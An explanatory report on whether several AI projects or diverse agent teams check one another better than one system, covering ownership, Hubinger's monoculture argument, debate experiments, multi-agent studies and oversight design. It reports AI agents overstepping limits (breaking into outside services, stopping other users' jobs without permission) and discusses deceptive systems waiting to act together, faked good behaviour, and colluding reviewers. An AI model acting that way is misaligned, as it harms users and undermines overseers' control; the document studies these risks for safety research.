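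Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. A single company could pause more easily, while competition would bring faster progress and better value for customers. If there are several, one company's refusal to make a harmful product may achieve little, because another can make it instead.

Several AI companies may have the same owners. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the voting rights in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500, and suggests that investors could buy shares in every plausible AGI company. Owners with a stake in all of them might discourage reckless racing, but could also push them all into the same mistake.

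Public ownership, which attracted more attention in 2026, raises the same issue. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) reports that Bruce Schneier, one of the early critics of software monoculture, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the United States to consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide the companies are not viable. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, supports nationalisation without that condition, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes public ownership altogether.

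None of these proposals requires a merger. A government could own several developers and let them keep working separately, which would preserve their different designs. But the government would still have much of the influence over them that worries Hadshar and Davidson, and it could merge them later with less resistance. For now, even Trump's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

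### Whether separate projects would differ

All these arguments for several projects assume that the projects would differ in ways that matter. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that the first advanced AI systems would probably be so alike that they would all be safe or all be unsafe. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing one. Competitors that trained their own would imitate what had already worked, because a failed attempt would be expensive. Developers would also use the first systems to help build later ones, which could inherit their goals and flaws. Reckless newcomers would arrive eventually, but by then their systems would be weak compared with everyone else's.

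If Hubinger is right, five projects would be close to the identical projects in the table, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on getting the first system right. There might also be no warning, because deceptive systems with similar goals could all behave well until they had a good chance of succeeding together.

Critics argued that companies might use the same learning algorithms but adapt their models with different data, and that this could affect whether each model is safe. Hubinger replied that adapting a very capable system mostly determines which task it does, not whether it is trying to do what people want. This disagreement is hard to settle by argument because it depends on how such systems form their goals.

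Critics also doubted that similar systems would cooperate so smoothly. Two identical systems can still come into conflict if each pursues its own interests or its user's. A deceptive system might also give itself away through incompetence, or act too early because it expected its developer to replace it. Hubinger replied that such a system would have less reason to hurry if its replacement was likely to have similar goals.

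Events since then give the argument mixed support. Several companies have trained their own leading models instead of using copies of one. These models make many of the same mistakes on tests, but models that make the same mistake in chemistry do not necessarily have the same goals. According to InternetUA, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of control in 2026 and tried to break into other organisations' online services. Such similar failures at two rival companies fit Hubinger's argument. But the agents did not wait for a moment when nobody could stop them, and members of Congress demanded explanations, so at least some dangerous behaviour does come with a warning.

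### How many people should hold power

The number of AI projects is a poor measure of how widely power is spread. One public project that answers to millions of voters could spread power more widely than five companies that each answer to one founder. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* instead estimates how many people should hold power after a period of extremely rapid AI progress if the future is to be nearly as good as possible. The estimate is roughly 10,000 to a million, assuming that these people differ from one another as much as people chosen at random.

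Part of this estimate comes from a simple model in which people divide up the resources of distant space. "Bodhisattvas" want to use these resources in the morally best way, and "rivals" want them for something incompatible. Everyone else cares mostly about what happens closer to home. If a share p of people are bodhisattvas, a share q are rivals and N people hold power, the expected fraction of the best possible outcome is

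p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ)

The first part is the bodhisattvas' average share of the resources when somebody wants those resources. The second is the probability that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. Adding people to a small group helps because each new person might be a bodhisattva, but the benefit levels off once the group almost certainly includes a bodhisattva or a rival.

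The model then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to nothing. The table uses assumed rates of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people.

| People who hold power | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, one person in 100,000 a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

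A larger group is more likely to include the one bodhisattva it needs to do well, but also more likely to include a destroyer, who alone could make it lose everything. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, which makes about 10,000 people the best number in this version of the model. The range extends to a million because Forethought doubts that one person could destroy so much, and because larger groups have other advantages. For example, people who care mainly about their own projects can agree to fund a common good that each cares about slightly. If each values a dollar spent on it a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their own project, a deal in which everyone contributes becomes worthwhile once at least 1,000 people take part.

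The numbers depend heavily on guesses. Forethought's estimates imply that anywhere from one person in four to one in a million is a bodhisattva. At one in four, a group of ten has a 94% chance of including one. At one in a million, the group would need about 2.9 million people for the same chance. Forethought acknowledges this sensitivity and thinks the true ideal is probably above its range, partly because the model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power. The model also assumes that there is a correct moral view, and that it is the one the model's author would accept after enough reflection.

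In the model, increasing the number of people in charge from one to five raises the expected value only from 0.01% to 0.05%, far less than giving thousands of people a say. The model is therefore a stronger argument for broad control of AI projects than for having several of them. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important. The members of such a group would probably also be more alike than the model assumes, particularly if they all worked at the same AI company.

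## Groups of different AI systems that check one another

Several AI projects may be safer than one if their systems can restrain any that goes wrong. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that nobody can fully align a very capable AI system, in the sense of guaranteeing that it always acts in line with human values. They propose creating many partly aligned agents with different aims instead, so that none can dominate the rest.

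AI agents that check one another could have different aims, a variety that has been called "agentic neurodivergence". One agent might try to produce the best overall outcome, another to follow strict rules, and others to seek the truth or explore new ideas. No central system would direct them, because that system would be one more agent that nobody could fully control.

### What the impossibility proof rules out

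The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* describes an agent that runs another program in the background. The agent's answers settle if that program stops and keep changing otherwise. A method that could predict whether any given agent's behaviour will settle would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

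No test can work on every possible agent, but people can still prove things about a particular one. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that counts to ten will stop, even though no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Engineers could likewise build an agent that cannot make payments above $100 and prove that the limit holds. Proving that an agent is honest is much harder, mainly because nobody has defined honesty precisely enough for a proof.

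Unpredictable behaviour also need not be harmful. A chess program can surprise its programmers with every move and still only play chess. Because the proof concerns only whether an agent's behaviour settles, it does not show that every advanced system will be misaligned.

The same reasoning applies to groups, because a hundred interacting agents are together one large computation, and no general method can predict whether they will keep one another in check. The supplement concedes that steering an AI system is "equally impossible for exactly the same reason". The paper still concludes that people, or AI systems on their side, could counteract harmful agents. That may be true, but the proof gives no more support to a diverse group than to a single well-tested system. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that very general AI agents will never be completely aligned with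 people, and examines which designs, ways of learning and built-in values would make them as safe as possible.

The case for diversity therefore depends on a second argument in the supplement, that if agents are independent and have unrelated objectives, the chance that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. But as with separate AI projects, each extra agent also makes it more likely that at least one turns harmful. The group is therefore safer than a single agent only if the other agents can stop the harmful one.

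### Debates among open and commercial models

To test their proposal, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues held debates on ten ethical questions, such as how to stop people from exploiting the Earth's resources. They used commercial models, including GPT-4 and Grok, and open models, which anyone can download and adapt. They told some models to put human welfare first, some to balance ecology and the economy, and others to maximise efficiency.

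Provocateurs intervened during each debate to disrupt any emerging consensus. A human expert in AI ethics played this role among the commercial models, and two AIs played it among the open ones. One AI made aggressive, contrarian arguments, and the other proposed extreme solutions, such as letting AI govern people to protect ecosystems.

The researchers analysed 1,029 comments. Software grouped the comments by meaning, and an index measured how steady each model's opinion was from one comment to the next. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), the index is

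stability = 0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × tone

Each term is high when a comment resembles what came before. The open models' comments formed more than 12 groups, while the commercial models' formed at most 5. The open models' opinions also changed much more often, usually under the provocateurs' influence.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) concludes that commercial models are hard to push into harmful positions but would also be hard to correct if they were already going wrong. The open models were supposedly more resilient as a group because they were easier to influence and produced more points of view.

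The experiment offers little support for that conclusion. The open models faced two AI provocateurs and the commercial ones faced a single person, so the difference may have come from the provocateurs. According to the earlier version of the paper, this probably explains some of the open models' greater variability. The index is also a rough measure, because three-fifths of it depends on tone and complexity, which can change even when an opinion stays the same.

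More importantly, the debates measured how varied the comments were, not how well the models prevented harm. An extreme proposal adds as much variety as a sensible objection. Two open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs, which suggests that a group that is easy to correct may also be easy to lead into harmful behaviour. A better test would start with one agent in the group already doing something harmful and measure how often the others stopped it.

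### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of using agents for practical tasks in which users' wishes conflicted. One was a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody. The other was a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could communicate. In the 77 scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers competed to get fixes into a software release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of people placed joint orders or bookings.

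The table shows results as a share of the best possible outcome. The clinic figures are for patients whose details arrived over several calls.

| Task and model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
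| Clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 57% |

In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents in these comparisons had different users and goals, but Paliskara and colleagues tested one model at a time. The study therefore shows what can happen when similar agents pursue different aims, which is part of the King's College proposal. It does not show what happens when the agents also reason differently.

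Many of the teams' problems came from agents that did not take part or did not act on information other agents had. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team at the clinic failed to book a patient whose details were scattered, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

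In the joint orders, the purchasing agent had nearly always been sent the user's request, but often completed the purchase before the request arrived. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with software that blocked the purchase until the agent had received all its messages. With this software, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded when rerun, compared with 46% without it.

In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that overrules others can evidently help the group, though the user whose job it stops may object.

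None of the agents in the study was deliberately faulty or hostile. A coordinator with a serious flaw could mismanage everybody's work, while a flaw in one user's agent might do less damage. The teams' poorer results should therefore be weighed against whatever protection separate agents provide.

### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Agents can also fail to check one another when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, but missing a case was fatal.

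Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to see whether teams of agents would settle a conflict between two instructions differently from a single agent. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

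With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. That is about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on another task.

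Much of the problem was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a danger when others could deal with it. Each programmer looked after its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, discover that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams did, but the difference was only 4 points among runs that were alike in these three behaviours.

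The evidence about the cause is good but incomplete. The AI system that classified the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its classifications. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of organising the team. Having programmers review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anybody's work, was much more effective. The table shows how many more sepsis cases the programs caught than an ordinary team's programs did.

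| Change | Extra cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (possibly chance) |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 |

The lead made the team test the program and fix problems. The document hardly changed how often the team did this, but it probably made each programmer more cautious. Only the combination was reliable across models. It also had a drawback, because a more cautious program treats more people who do not have sepsis.

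Every agent in the team, including the safety lead, was a copy of the same model, so the improvement came from responsibility and authority, not from a different way of thinking. A copy can catch a mistake caused by how the team divided the work. But if the model itself was wrong about the symptoms of sepsis, the safety lead would probably be wrong about them too.

Copies can also be told to behave differently. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents learned of an earlier success, and in all 24 groups every agent then chose the same option. In another test, the researchers gave each agent a private number and told those with a number below 0.22 to choose something else. A rule like this can stop agents from crowding into one option, but it does not give any of them knowledge that the others lack.

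### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

Developers who combine several methods of making one AI system safe also need the methods to have different weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven methods under seven conditions in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to find out which might fail together. The table covers four of these methods. With human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. AI feedback replaces the human raters with another model that follows written principles. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

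| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost | Works | Works | Unclear | Works |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | May fail | May fail | May fail | Works |
| AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | Works | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Works | May fail | May fail | Works |
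| Training on a narrow bad habit causes wider bad behaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Works |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Works |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Every condition that could make human feedback fail could also make AI feedback fail. Suppose a model writes a safety plan for a chemical plant, and finding the error in it is as hard as writing a correct plan. A human rater who misses the error rewards the model for a dangerous answer, and an AI rater of similar ability may do the same. Using both raters would then make the developer more confident without adding much protection against such errors.

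Debate and representation engineering complement each other. Debate might expose a model whose faked good behaviour could fool representation engineering. Representation engineering, unlike debate, does not depend on a judge who can follow the argument. But a model that learned to behave well only in situations like those in its training could defeat both.

These comparisons are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. The table shows the conditions under which methods might fail together but not how likely that is, and one very likely condition could matter more than the other six. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice. Still, the analysis gives developers a reason to value an unreliable method that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that resembles what they already use.

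In Dung and Mai's analysis, the methods with the fewest weaknesses also put developers at the greatest disadvantage. One of them, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to choose them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might choose them instead.

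### Different professional codes

Eli Lehrer, president of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, wants AI systems to differ in their ethics. In *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (2025), he points out that medical ethics require a doctor to admit a mistake, while a lawyer advising the same doctor has to recommend silence. Neither code is wrong, because the two professions have different duties.

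Lehrer proposes that AI systems doing dangerous specialist work, such as surgery or engineering, follow the code of the relevant profession. Governments or private bodies would certify them and could withdraw their special powers if they failed. General-purpose systems would have more freedom, within the law, and would develop different moral outlooks through feedback from trainers and users. Lehrer fears that if every system had the same assumptions and safety settings, one flaw could affect billions of them.

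Some narrow systems of this kind already exist. Rebbe.io, a Jewish religious assistant, discusses dietary law in detail but refuses to recommend a kosher restaurant, because that would mix religious judgement with personal preference.

Different codes could make some conflicts visible. If a hospital's medical system recommended telling a patient about a mistake and its legal system advised against it, the managers would at least know they had a choice to make. But if both systems used the same underlying model and it had the wrong safe dose for a drug, the difference in their codes would not reveal the error. Lehrer suggests that copies of one model, each trained by different people, could check each other. This is more plausible for values than for facts, because even rival companies' models often choose the same wrong answers.

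Lehrer wants professional systems to have special duties only within their own field, just as a psychiatrist has no duty to intervene when a disturbed stranger poses no imminent risk. The sepsis experiment suggests that this limit creates another difficulty. The programmers in Srinivasan's teams also kept to their assigned work, and nobody corrected harm that fell outside everyone's assignments. A professional code for AI would probably need to require systems to report serious dangers outside their own field, even if someone else handled the response.

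Lehrer also considers the objection that these boundaries would be pointless if one system became better than people at everything. He replies that ability does not give a system the right to decide everything, and that even a superintelligence would need servers, energy and markets, which people could divide among separate institutions. The second point holds only if people still control those things, which many who fear superintelligence doubt.

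### When another system works as a check

Suppose one agent proposes a harmful action and another reviews it. The reviewer prevents the harm only if it does not share the first agent's mistake, notices the problem, and has the authority to object effectively. The chance of preventing the harm is the product of the chances of meeting each condition, given that the earlier ones have been met. The figures in this table are invented, but they show why variety alone may achieve little.

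| Reviewer | Does not share the mistake | Notices | Objects effectively | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model, no clear responsibility | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Fully independent model, no clear responsibility | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Same model, named safety lead | 30% | 90% | 90% | 24% |
| Different model, named safety lead | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |

The first step is the hardest to verify from the outside, because agents that share a mistake appear to confirm one another. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar or ambiguous situation as a possible warning. Suppose 10% of proposed actions are harmful, and each of two reviewers approves all the harmless actions and 10% of the harmful ones. If the reviewers are independent, an action they both approve has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If they always make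 the same mistakes, the chance is 1.1%, about ten times as high, even though the approvals look the same in both cases. Like Ghanem, Gradient Institute recommends using different kinds of checks, including human review.

To notice a problem, a reviewer needs to see the whole result and have time to examine it. Organisations can meet some of these needs without buying another model, for instance by requiring an agent to test the complete program or read its messages before it acts.

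Agents may also detect a problem and not report it. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that agents that seem aligned individually may come to collude as they interact repeatedly. It proposes rules for the whole group in addition to training each agent. A reviewer that seldom communicates with the agents it checks might be less likely to collude, but it would also have less information about their work.

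Giving reviewers the authority to block actions is risky because a reviewer can be wrong. If every reviewer could block an action alone, there would be many more false alarms, as there would be if each partner in an international AI project held a kill switch. Giving this authority to a single safety lead would cause fewer false alarms, but everyone would then depend on its judgement. An organisation could let the reviewer pause an action but not choose a replacement, and have a person settle the dispute. This would limit the damage a faulty reviewer could do, provided that the decision can wait and the person understands the problem well enough to decide.
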